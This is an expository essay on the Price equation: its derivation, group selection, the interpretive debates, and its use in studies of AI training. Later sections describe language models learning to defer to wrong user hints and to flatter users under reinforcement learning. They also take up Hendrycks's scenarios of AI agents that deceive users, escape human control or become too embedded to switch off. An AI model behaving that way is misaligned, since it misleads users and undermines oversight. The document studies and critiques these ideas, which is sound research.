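# The Price equation and selection pressures on AI systems

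## The Price equation: derivation, groups and limits

The Price equation is a formula in evolutionary theory for how the average of a trait changes from one population to the next. It splits the change into two parts, one due to some members leaving more descendants than others and one due to descendants differing from their ancestors. George R. Price published it in 1970 and extended it in 1972 to populations made up of groups. Since none of its terms refers to genes, people have also used it in ecology, in economics and most recently in arguments about artificial intelligence, such as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. The equation rests on very few assumptions, so little can be concluded from it without further facts about the population.

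Price was an American chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later at IBM. In 1967 he moved to London and took up evolutionary biology (Frank 1995, *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*). He came to the equation through the English biologist W. D. Hamilton's 1964 theory of kin selection, which explained how altruism could evolve: helping can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of the two parties, exceeds the cost to the helper. Price set out to derive this result and arrived at something more general. Hamilton had measured relatedness by common descent, whereas Price used the statistical association between the two parties' genes, whatever its source. That association can be negative, in which case an act that harms both parties can spread. Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970) presented the genetics as one application of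 "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general", and Hamilton rebuilt his theory on Price's formula the same year.

### From an average to the equation

A population has n members. Each has a trait value z, which can represent anything measurable, such as height or the presence of a gene. In the example below, z is 1 for a member that cooperates and 0 for one that does not. Each member also has a fitness w, the number of descendants it leaves. Fitness here does not imply quality. A bar marks an average over the population, so w̄ is the mean fitness and z̄ is the mean trait value, which in the example is the share of cooperators.

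The expectation, E, is just the average over all ancestors. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive when members with a high z tend to leave more descendants than the rest, and negative when they tend to leave fewer.

The one unusual step is that Price assigns every descendant to its ancestor. For a member with trait value z, z′ is the average trait value among its descendants, and Δz = z′ − z is the difference between that average and the member's own value.

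The n members leave nw̄ descendants in all. A member with w descendants of average trait z′ contributes wz′ to the descendants' total, so the total is nE(wz′). Dividing it by the number of descendants gives the new average:

z̄′ = E(wz′)/w̄

The change in the average is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = E(wz′)/w̄ − z̄

Now multiply by w̄ and replace z′ with z + Δz:

w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) + E(wΔz) − w̄z̄

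By the definition above, E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z. That leaves the Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Dividing this equation by w̄ gives the change in the mean, Δz̄, as the sum of a selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, and a transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄. No step involves an approximation. A member without descendants has no z′, but its w is zero, so any value assigned to its Δz does not affect the result.

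For example, a population might consist of two groups of ten, the first with 8 cooperators and the second with 2. In a group where the share of cooperators is p, each cooperator leaves 5p offspring and each other member leaves 5p + 1. Offspring are the same type as their parents. Both types leave more offspring in a group with more cooperators, but within any group, cooperators leave fewer offspring than the other members.

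| | Cooperators | Others | Share before | Cooperators' offspring | Others' offspring | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 8 × 4 = 32 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 0.76 |
| Second group | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 0.11 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 34 | 26 | 0.567 |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall, from 0.50 to 0.567, and the equation gives the same result. Twenty parents leave 60 offspring, so w̄ = 3. The average of wz is 34/20 = 1.7, so the covariance is 1.7 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing by 3 gives a selection term of 0.067, which equals the overall rise. The transmission term is zero because offspring match their parents.

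### Selection between and within groups

Price's 1972 paper shows where the paradox comes from. Treat each group as though it were a single member, with a fitness W equal to the average fitness inside it and a trait Z equal to its share of cooperators. The equation holds for groups as it does for individuals:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

But the change inside a group, ΔZ, is itself a change in an average, so the equation applies to it too. For each group, WΔZ equals the covariance of w and z among its own members, plus their own transmission term. Leaving that last piece at zero for now and substituting gives the multilevel form:

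w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov(w, z) within each group)

In the example the groups have mean fitnesses of 4.2 and 1.8 and cooperator shares of 0.8 and 0.2. The covariance between groups is 0.36, which after division by w̄ contributes +0.120. Within each group the covariance is −0.16, which contributes −0.053. The sum is the same 0.067 as before. (Groups of unequal size count in proportion to their membership.)

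One can repeat the substitution for groups within groups, down to any level. Whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends on the choice of members, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. The −0.053 is a selection term if the members are individuals, but if they are groups it is a transmission term, a loss that occurs as each group turns into its successor.

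Hamilton used the multilevel form in 1975 and thought it gave a "formal separation of levels of selection". It suited the old problem of altruism, where a trait helps the group but handicaps its bearer. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) traces essentially all modern discussion of group selection to Price's expansion and Hamilton's development of it.

Hamilton's rule for kin selection comes from dividing the same covariance differently. In the example, an individual's fitness is 1 − z + 5p. Cooperators live on average in a group where p is 0.68, and other members in one where it is 0.32. The difference of 0.36 serves as relatedness. Multiplied by the benefit of 5, it gives 1.8, which exceeds the cost of 1, so cooperation spreads. Multiplying the surplus of 0.8 by the variance of z, which is 0.25, gives the covariance of 0.2 again. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation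 made clear*, concludes from results like this that the long dispute between supporters of kin selection and of group selection was largely without substance, since both sides were dividing the same quantity.

### When offspring differ from their parents

Now suppose that one in ten of the cooperators' offspring defect. Δz is then −0.1 for every cooperator and zero for everyone else, so E(wΔz) is 1.7 × −0.1 = −0.17. The transmission term is therefore −0.057. This cancels most of the gain from selection, so the share of cooperators ends at 0.51 instead of 0.567. At a defection rate of about 12 per cent, the two terms would cancel and the share would stay at one half.

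Frank stresses that the transmission term includes every influence on the average that the selection term leaves out. Mutation and faulty copying are the obvious sources, but a lightning strike or a new source of food also counts, so the label "transmission" is a little misleading.

Neither term accounts for newcomers with no ancestor in the parent population. If ten outsiders who do not cooperate join the 60 offspring in the original example, the share of cooperators drops from 0.567 to 0.49. Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith added a term for such arrivals in 2009.

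### Why the average forecasts nothing

In the version without defection, the share of cooperators has reached 0.567. If the two groups stay separate, another generation under the same rules raises it to about 0.63. If they merge into one group of 60, it falls to about 0.49. Both cases start from the same average, use the same fitness rule and produce the same number of offspring, 196, but they differ in whom the cooperators live among. In the separate groups, relatedness is still about 0.36. In the merged group it is zero because everyone shares the same p, so only the cooperators' handicap affects their share.

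Extrapolating from the separate groups would also be unsafe. Their overall share of cooperators peaks at about 0.64 in the generation after that and then falls to 0.60, because the first group by then far outnumbers the second and the falling share of cooperators within it determines the overall trend.

Biologists call this the problem of dynamic sufficiency. The equation calculates the change in the average from a covariance, so using it again requires the next covariance. Frank shows that the covariance depends on the average of wz, whose own change depends on the average of w²z, which depends in turn on that of w³z, and so on without end. The regress stops only if some assumption ties the higher quantities to the lower ones. Such an assumption provides closure by specifying how fitness depends on the trait, how the trait passes on and how the population is arranged, and the identity can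 then be used to make a forecast. In the example, the formulas 5p and 5p + 1, faithful inheritance and a decision about merging provide closure, and none of the three comes from the Price equation.

### The dispute over explanation

Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, has argued since 2005 that much of the literature forgets this. His 2005 paper included a close reading of Price's original article and objected that Price wavers between treating w and z as data and treating them as quantities in a model. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen 2024) repeats the objection. If w and z are data, the covariance only describes what happened to these particular members. Suppose a population consists of two parents, one with a certain gene and two offspring, the other with neither. The equation holds, and fitness rises by exactly 2 with the gene, but this doesn't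 show that the gene adds two offspring, even though the data cover the entire population.

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) made the charge of emptiness more bluntly in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent*, comparing the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than the opponent. Others had used the equation to derive the claim that any model of group selection can be recast in terms of kin selection. Van Veelen and colleagues presented a simple model in which this claim fails, but added that extra assumptions can usually repair results of this kind.

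Frank answered that same year. He had called the equation a mathematical tautology in 1995, but he did not think this counted against it, since much of mathematics consists of writing one thing in two ways, and some forms make it easier to see things that others obscure. He argued that the equation forecasts as well as any other method that starts from the same assumptions, and that sufficiency is a property of those assumptions. He pointed out, with some irritation, that his critics made almost the same point while citing him as an opponent. Gardner replies to the football joke that a child who asks how to win a match does need to hear that the aim is to score more goals. On this view the equation defines selection in a way general enough to cover every particular model, and was never meant to predict.

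The two sides hardly differ on prediction. The remaining criticism is about what the terms mean. Price also wrote the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance, where the slope is that of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait. Van Veelen (2020), in *The problem with the price equation*, argues that this slope can be read as the trait's effect on fitness only if the fitness function has the right form. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen demonstrates the problem by simulating 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values (z) from 0 to 1. Expected offspring were 1 + z², so the true linear coefficient was zero. The straight-line version of the equation gave a slope of 0.984, yet its two sides were still exactly equal. A version with a squared term also balanced, and its coefficients were close to the true ones. Every statistical model with at least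 a constant and a linear term has its own such identity, and because all of these identities are always true, their truth is no reason to prefer one.

The cooperation example shows the same thing. The slope of fitness on cooperation is +0.8 when the two groups are separate and −1 after they merge, under the same rule. Yet a cooperator in the first group who stopped cooperating would leave 4.5 offspring instead of 4, so the +0.8 does not mean that cooperating increases a member's own offspring. The slope combines the effect of a member's own behaviour with the effect of the other members of its group. Frank would presumably agree, since his own method splits fitness among several predictors, which he regards as a natural extension of the equation. But choosing the predictors requires knowledge of the case.

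### When the terms are causes

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka (2020) examine what we would have to know before attributing the selection and transmission terms to separate causes. They start from the familiar point that a trait can covary with fitness without affecting it, for instance because something else affects both. With groups, it is easier to mistake covariance for causation. Fast deer outlive slow deer, so a herd with many fast deer does better than a herd with few. The between-group covariance is positive even though living in a fast herd doesn't benefit any deer. In the same two groups of ten as before, if each bearer of the trait leaves 4 offspring and everyone else leaves 2, whatever their group, the between-group term is +0.06. Hamilton's "formal separation" therefore separates averages and leaves open whether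 there is a cause at the group level.

A less familiar difficulty is that w appears in both terms, so a change in fitnesses can alter the transmission term as well. Okasha and Otsuka propose a counterfactual test, which removes one cause, holds everything else fixed, and measures how much the outcome changes. In the example with defecting offspring, the share rose by 0.010. Without the defections it would have risen by 0.067, so they made a difference of −0.057. Had every parent left three offspring, with the defections still in place, the share would have fallen by 0.050, so selection made a difference of +0.060. The two differences add up to 0.003 rather than 0.010 because the causes interact. Only cooperators have offspring that change, and cooperators also leave more offspring, 3.4 on average against 2.6. The differences sum to the total only when fitness is uncorrelated with errors in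 transmission.

Even this test needs the causal assumption that fitness does not influence the trait or the errors. Okasha and Otsuka therefore recommend writing down a causal model first and reading the terms as estimates of its parameters. In one of their examples, a gene raises fertility but also sends its bearers towards a radioactive area, where they die sooner and their offspring mutate more. In that case the terms no longer match distinct mechanisms. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that the analysis gives most reason to worry about hidden common causes of this kind, yet Okasha and Otsuka set them aside for simplicity. He also finds their counterfactuals poorly grounded and would rather use partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side.

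The breeder's equation is an example of what a causal model adds. It predicts the response to selection by multiplying the heritability of a trait by the difference in the trait's average between the chosen parents and the whole stock. It follows from the Price equation if no hidden factor links fitness to the offspring's trait and transmission has no average bias. These conditions never hold exactly in a finite herd, so the prediction is nearly always slightly wrong, but breeders can make it before the calves are born.

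## Model training described as selection

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a slight increase in each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would change its error. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats both steps many times.

Nothing in this procedure reproduces. One set of parameters exists before the step and one after it. If that set is the whole population, w cannot vary, so the covariance is zero and the entire change falls in the transmission term of the Price equation. This is correct but not very helpful. Anyone who wants to describe training as selection has to define the population differently. Some researchers treat the actual parameters as the centre of a population of alternatives. Others use the answers that a model might give as the population.

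### From Bayes' rule to a law of learning

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts with a population of alternatives, and its simplest case is Bayesian updating. Suppose someone thinks that a coin lands heads either 50 or 80 per cent of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The coin then lands heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the chance of heads under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The hypotheses are the members of the population, and their probabilities are their shares of it. The fitness w is the likelihood divided by its average, 0.65, which gives 0.77 for the fair coin and 1.23 for the biased one. If z is the chance of heads under each hypothesis, its average rises from 0.65 to 0.685, and this increase of 0.035 equals Cov(w,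 z). The transmission term is zero because the hypotheses do not change.

Most training algorithms keep no list of alternatives. To reach them, Frank uses Price's rewriting of the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. He writes θ for the trait, since the traits are now parameters, and scales fitness so that w̄ = 1. With many parameters, the slopes of fitness form a list f, which he calls the force. The variances and covariances of the parameters form a table M, the metric. The selection term is then Mf. The transmission term becomes b, the bias, and Frank adds a noise term ξ that averages zero:

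Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The last step is to shrink the population's spread. As the alternatives get closer together, the slope of fitness becomes the gradient at a single point, which is what gradient descent calculates. But the variances also shrink to zero, so they can no longer supply M. Frank argues that the size of the step depends only on the terms of the law, not on the frequencies behind them, so an algorithm can use an M chosen by its designer. In a population, M is the variation that exists. From this step on, the shared form doesn't imply that evolution and training share a mechanism.

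Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient from a random batch of the training data. Adam, a widely used refinement, also keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

| | Natural selection | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Average traits of the population | The network's parameters | The network's parameters |
| f | Slope of fitness on each trait | Gradient of performance | Gradient of performance |
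| M | Variances and covariances of the traits | One step size for all parameters | A step size for each parameter, smaller where recent gradients were large |
| b | Differences between parents and offspring | None | Momentum, a push in the direction of past gradients |
| ξ | Chance, such as genetic drift | Sampling error from the batch | Sampling error from the batch |

In a population, M is the variation among its members, so a population that varies little in some direction moves little in that direction, however strong the selection. Newton's method for finding the top of a surface uses the inverse of the curvature as its M, so it takes long steps where the surface curves little and short steps where it curves sharply.

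### Which algorithms simulate evolution

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) accepts this unification but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative". Frank's law sorts the parts of any algorithm into four categories, but it doesn't identify a kind of reproduction or a pattern of fitness that would produce the algorithm, or show whether any could. Grimmer's main example is the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the law without deriving it from genetic drift.

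Grimmer therefore begins with a population and works towards the algorithm. His organisms reproduce asexually, and each one's genotype is a full set of parameters. Offspring inherit it with small random mutations of variance μ². Fitness depends on the genotype and the environment but not on what other organisms do. He follows one group of relatives whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve. In each generation, the group's average genotype moves up the gradient of log fitness by an amount proportional to the group's variance, σ². This variance acts as the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step.

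The calculation holds only while the group is narrow, but mutation keeps widening it. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of the group in each generation. The average of that part differs by chance from the average of the whole, and this difference is the noise. Its variance must equal μ² minus the change in σ². For example, if μ² is 0.0010 and the learning rate falls from 0.0050 to 0.0048, the noise must have a variance of 0.0012. The learning rate cannot rise by more than μ² in one step, because only mutation can widen the group.

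Gradient descent with exactly this noise simulates a lineage in an asexual population, provided that log fitness replaces (negative) error. Ordinary training is not such a simulation because it doesn't include this noise. Random batches of data don't supply it either, since in Grimmer's scheme they correspond to an environment that changes between generations.

Adding noise is not enough to describe Adam as selection, because Adam's momentum keeps the parameters moving even where the gradient is zero, whereas a population without differences in fitness can move only by drift. Grimmer replaces the momentum with extra variance along the direction of past gradients. This strengthens the current gradient when it points the same way and has no effect when it points at right angles. He also makes the step size independent of the gradient at the current point. On a standard test that involves climbing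 along a narrow curved ridge, the altered Adam still succeeded, while plain gradient ascent with noise mostly wandered.

### A model's answers as the population

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) treat a language model's outputs as the population. They study reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method they use, GRPO, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the average for that prompt.

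The members of this population are all the pairs of a prompt and a possible answer, and each member's share is the probability that the pair occurs. The fitness w of an answer is its probability after an update divided by its probability before, so an answer that becomes twice as likely has a fitness of 2. The trait z can be any score for an answer, such as its length or how much it flatters the user. Because the probabilities sum to one both before and after the update, the mean fitness w̄ is 1, and the selection term Cov(w, z)/w̄ simplifies to Cov(w, z).

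Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct and long, 10 per cent correct and short, 20 per cent wrong and long, and 30 per cent wrong and short. An update that rewards only correctness gives every correct answer a fitness of 1.4 and every wrong one a fitness of 0.6. The share of long answers rises from 0.60 to 0.68, because 0.4 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, and the covariance between fitness and length is 0.08. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for the rise or fall of a trait that the reward does not target. They compare it to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness, which within a few generations also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

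They first tested the idea in a toy simulation small enough to calculate every term exactly. It had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which alone determined its chance of a reward. Some answers also had a trait, which the researchers made either more or less common among high-quality answers. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread if it went with high quality and declined if it went with low quality, although the rewards were the same in every version. A trait that no answer has cannot spread, because training only reweights existing answers. This limit matters less for a real language model, which gives nearly every text some tiny probability. Behaviour that looks new is then an answer that was already possible and has become likely, so no mutation is required.

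The next experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint, for instance that the user's guess was B, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In separate runs the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, and a control group trained without hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update.

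They measured deference by asking each model a fixed set of 512 questions with two different wrong hints, and counting how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint named that option. A score of 0 means changing the hint makes no difference, and 1 means the model always copies it. By the end of training, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The other models, including the control group, scored close to 0. In every condition, the sum of the covariances over the 100 updates was within 0.033 of the measured change.

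However, deferring to hints itself raised the model's reward during training, even though the reward criterion did not include hints. A model that guesses among four options gets 25 per cent right, while one that copies hints that are correct half the time gets 50 per cent right. Deference was therefore a learned shortcut, unlike the foxes' ears, which did not make them tamer. The toy simulation is the clearer example of hitchhiking.

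The last experiment tracked traits inside Qwen3.5-2B-Base while the model trained on school maths problems. The traits came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate features. The researchers followed fifteen of the 32,768 features: the five that correlated most strongly with correct answers before training, the five that did so with wrong answers, and five with almost no correlation. Each answer's value for a trait was that feature's highest activation in the answer.

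Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers kept rising afterwards. For the ten features correlated with reward, the estimated and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98. The slope was 1.02, where 1 would mean that the estimates were the right size on average.

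### Why the transmission term was zero

Neither language-model experiment had a transmission term, but for different reasons. Whether an answer matches a hint depends only on the text, so the answer's score stays the same when the model changes. A feature's activation also depends on the model, so the same answer can have a different score after an update. Soubki and colleagues prevented this by measuring the features at layer 12 and training only the layers above it.

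They then repeated the experiment with all 24 layers in training. For the five features that went with correct answers, the average size of the transmission term was 55 per cent of the observed change, against 2 per cent for the five that went with wrong answers. One feature fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates even though selection was raising it by about 0.10, because the model's internal response to the same answers fell by about 0.15. The decline alone would have suggested that training selected against the feature. The first estimates of these two components depended heavily on a few sampled answers, but fresh samples confirmed that they had opposite signs. In ordinary training, where developers don't freeze half the network, an internal trait can therefore change a good deal without any selection.

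### Accounting and forecasting

The close agreement in these experiments shows that a few hundred or a thousand sampled answers can be enough to estimate the covariance. It does not confirm a theory of training, because the equation holds for any update.

It is not a prediction either, because w can be calculated only after the update, from the probabilities that the updated model gives to the answers. By then one can also measure the trait directly, as the researchers did to check their estimates. They describe the method as accounting and say that a forecast would require closure, which here means a rule for how the model and its traits will change next. If each update multiplied an answer's probability by a known factor that depended only on that answer's reward, the covariance of reward and trait would be enough to forecast the next step. But in a neural network all answers depend on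 the same parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probability of others, whatever their rewards.

The results for internal features come closest to a forecast, because the features' correlations with reward before training indicated the direction in which most of them would move, though not how far. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout training, and suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward if one grows. They also propose, but do not test, hitchhiking as a cause of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour more broadly.

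### The comparison with human evolution

An older argument compares training to evolution without using an equation. Natural selection shaped humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes directly and through relatives. Yet people use contraception, and few care how many copies of their genes exist. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* describes how some AI researchers infer from this that an AI system will not adopt the goals of its training by default. They reason that evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence, and that humans did not adopt its target as their own goal. In the version known as the "sharp left turn", the failure becomes apparent when the system's abilities suddenly increase, as human abilities did.

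*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects both parts of this. On the leap in abilities, Pope points out that animals learn throughout their lives and lose what they have learned when they die. A human brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of this learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers do not discard learning on that scale, so Pope sees no comparable gain for AI systems from preserving more of it. He still thinks very fast progress is possible, for instance if AI systems take over AI research, but says evolution is no guide to it.

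On goals, Pope argues that evolution never trained human behaviour directly. It produced brains with their own reward signals, none of which refers to genetic fitness, and each brain then learned from its surroundings. A person in a modern city is therefore the product of a new training run, not an ancestral human in unfamiliar conditions. In the Price equation, most of the recent change in what people want would fall under the transmission term, because their genes have barely changed. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. The contrast is weaker if a system keeps learning after its training ends, because gradient descent shapes that later learning only indirectly.

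Pope concludes that forecasts about AI should not cite evolution at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. A reply in the discussion of *Response* defends Pope by arguing that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case one is not evidence about the other. This defense seems right about the leap in abilities, because Pope identifies a specific mechanism and explains why it doesn't carry over to AI. It is less decisive for the broader worry, which requires only that a process can select for one thing and produce another.

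Others deny that humans are a failure by evolution's measure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* cites the size of the human population as evidence of success. *The evolution argument sucks* adds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive in 2026, because children's survival also depends on many other things people do. But it treats this point as less important than the many other differences between evolution and training.

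*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known proponents of the evolution argument. It likens the complaint that humans don't want to maximise their genetic fitness to a complaint that language models don't want to maximise their reward signal. A more useful question is how closely the animals or models match what their breeder or developer selected for. Breeding is an imperfect comparison too, since a breeder has to wait for chance to produce a useful variant, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust the model. But experiments on models, such as the one with user hints, can answer the question of how closely they match.

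## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours selfish AIs

Price thought the subject of selection extended beyond biology. In *The Nature of Selection*, written in about 1971 and published posthumously in 1995, he hoped for a general theory of selection comparable to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. His examples of selection included trial-and-error learning and a chemical solution in which pure crystals grow while irregular ones dissolve.

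Generalised Darwinism is the view that Darwin's logic also applies outside biology, for instance to ideas, languages and companies. Its supporters usually rely on three conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble those they come from (inheritance), and some variants must spread more than others (differences in fitness). *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies these conditions to AI and concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

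### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects many different AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. He also expects these agents to inherit much from earlier systems, a process he calls retention. Developers copy and modify existing systems, and AIs may learn from other AIs or design new ones. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before.

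In Hendrycks's argument, a system's fitness is the degree to which it propagates. People run more copies of agents that are useful, but also of agents that only seem useful. An agent built so tightly into a company's operations that nobody dares switch it off is more likely to still be running later than one that is easy to switch off.

So far this is a modest claim, since Hendrycks points out that car designs and musical genres also meet Lewontin's conditions. His next claim, that competition will weaken human control, matters more to the argument. Companies that let AIs make decisions with little supervision will outperform more cautious rivals. Some will also loosen the rules, for example by telling an agent not to get caught breaking the law rather than not to break it. An agent with looser rules has more options, so it will generally do better. Hendrycks thinks the history of AI already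 shows this loss of control. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but modern networks acquire abilities that their developers neither planned nor fully understand. If AIs eventually develop other AIs, many generations could pass within minutes, and the original designers' intentions would soon have little influence.

Evolution has also produced altruism; vampire bats, for example, feed hungry members of their group. But Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms behind altruism would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and humans may have little to offer much more capable AIs. Group selection would not help either, because a group of AIs that included humans would lose to one without them unless the humans contributed something.

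Hendrycks argues that kin selection would make AIs favour their own kind, because they will have far more in common with each other than with us. (He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, since relatedness has to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, but his conclusion does not depend on this.) Under Price's statistical version of relatedness, however, a tendency to help people could spread if the help ended up benefiting other AIs with the same tendency, for instance because satisfied users ran more copies of them. In practice this is a form of reciprocity, so it would also last only while AIs depended on people.

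In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the objection that people choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose which animals to mate. He argues that these people often have little real choice. A company selects whatever keeps it competitive, and if it rejects a selfish but effective system, another company may build one. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection, and says that on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

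### Three appeals to the Price equation

Hendrycks uses the Price equation at three points. He first observes that it does not refer to genetics or biology. But the equation also holds for populations in which nothing harmful spreads, so its generality is not evidence about AI.

He then writes that the equation formally justifies each of Lewontin's conditions. A simple model of inheritance shows how far this is right. Suppose that descendants keep a fraction h of their ancestor's difference from the average, and that some other influence shifts every descendant's trait by b. Then z′ = z̄ + h(z − z̄) + b, and the Price equation becomes:

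Δz̄ = h Cov(w, z)/w̄ + b

If either the trait or fitness does not vary, the covariance is zero. If descendants do not resemble their ancestors, h is zero. In each case selection has no lasting effect, so all three conditions are necessary. But they do not determine the sign of the covariance or whether b outweighs it.

Suppose that 20 of 100 AI agents deceive their users. Each honest agent leaves 2 copies, and the copies replace the originals. The table shows three possibilities for the deceptive agents, all of which satisfy Lewontin's conditions.

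| | Honest copies | Deceptive copies | Selection term | Transmission term | Deceptive share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agents leave 2.5 copies each | 160 | 50 | +0.038 | 0 | 0.238 |
| Deceptive agents leave 1.5 copies each | 160 | 30 | −0.042 | 0 | 0.158 |
| They leave 2.5 each, but developers correct a fifth of those copies | 170 | 40 | +0.038 | −0.048 | 0.190 |

In the last case, deception becomes rarer even though selection favours it (in the formula, h is 0.8 and b is −0.04). The example shows that the direction of evolutionary pressure is an open question, as well as its intensity, and that even strong pressure may not decide the outcome. Hendrycks, however, writes that once the basic conditions hold, the only open question is how intense the pressure will be.

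His appendix states the conditions more precisely, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must covary with propagation, partly because it causes propagation, and descendants must retain it without "developmental bias", which means that b is zero in the formula. These conditions are enough for the trait to evolve, but they must hold for the trait in question, so it is not enough that AIs differ in fitness. For harmful traits, Hendrycks mostly offers plausible scenarios and analogies with animals rather than estimates of the covariance.

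Hendrycks uses the equation a third time to argue that retention does not require reproduction. He says that the equation requires only similarity between one iteration and the next. It does not require even that, because it still balances when h is zero. It does require an ancestor for every descendant, and ancestors can be hard to identify in AI development. A new model might combine one company's architecture with text written by another company's model, and the size of each term depends on which source counts as the parent.

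### When "selfish" means "fit"

Hendrycks defines selfish organisms as those that tend to increase the chance that their own information will propagate. Since w measures propagation, a trait z that consists of a tendency to propagate will covary positively with w almost by definition, although a variant with this tendency can still fail to propagate by chance. Under this definition, natural selection favours selfish AIs, but it doesn't follow that they harm anyone.

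Hendrycks usually adds that selfish behaviour is "often" at others' expense, but some of his examples are very broad. They include AIs charming enough that people become attached to them, and AIs that take over a task and leave someone unemployed, even if they have no concept of what a human is. A translation program that spreads because it translates well would also fit the definition.

*Evolutionary Pressures*, in his later textbook, the AI Safety Book, defines selfishness more narrowly, as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others. This is closer to what people fear, but the positive covariance no longer follows from the definition. One would have to show that AIs that harm people spread more than those that don't. This is quite plausible for some traits. People often reward answers that agree with what they already believe, so an AI that flatters its users may well spread.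 But evidence about flattery has little bearing on whether AIs that seek power would spread.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a proper model of Hendrycks's argument. He wondered why Hendrycks drew such extreme conclusions from verbal arguments when evolutionary biology and economics have so many models. He wanted any model to include two simple facts. People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people look for ruthless assistants. People can also give AIs contracts that reward good results, as they do with employees, and can stop investing in AIs that don't do the work. Both points are reasons to expect a negative covariance between harmful traits and propagation, though Cowen claims them only for the early stages. An AI can please people without being good for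 them, however, which weakens the first point. Researchers have since built formal models of how markets and users select AI systems.

### Breeding and domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich gave the most detailed reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a bare minimum. They use a framework of Godfrey-Smith's to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical animal population, variation is undirected, offspring inherit only from their parents, and small changes accumulate over many generations. AI engineers, by contrast, have some idea of what a change will do, borrow features from rival systems and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection has less influence on such a process. In the Price equation, features that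 engineers copy from a rival into an existing line of models would count towards the transmission term.

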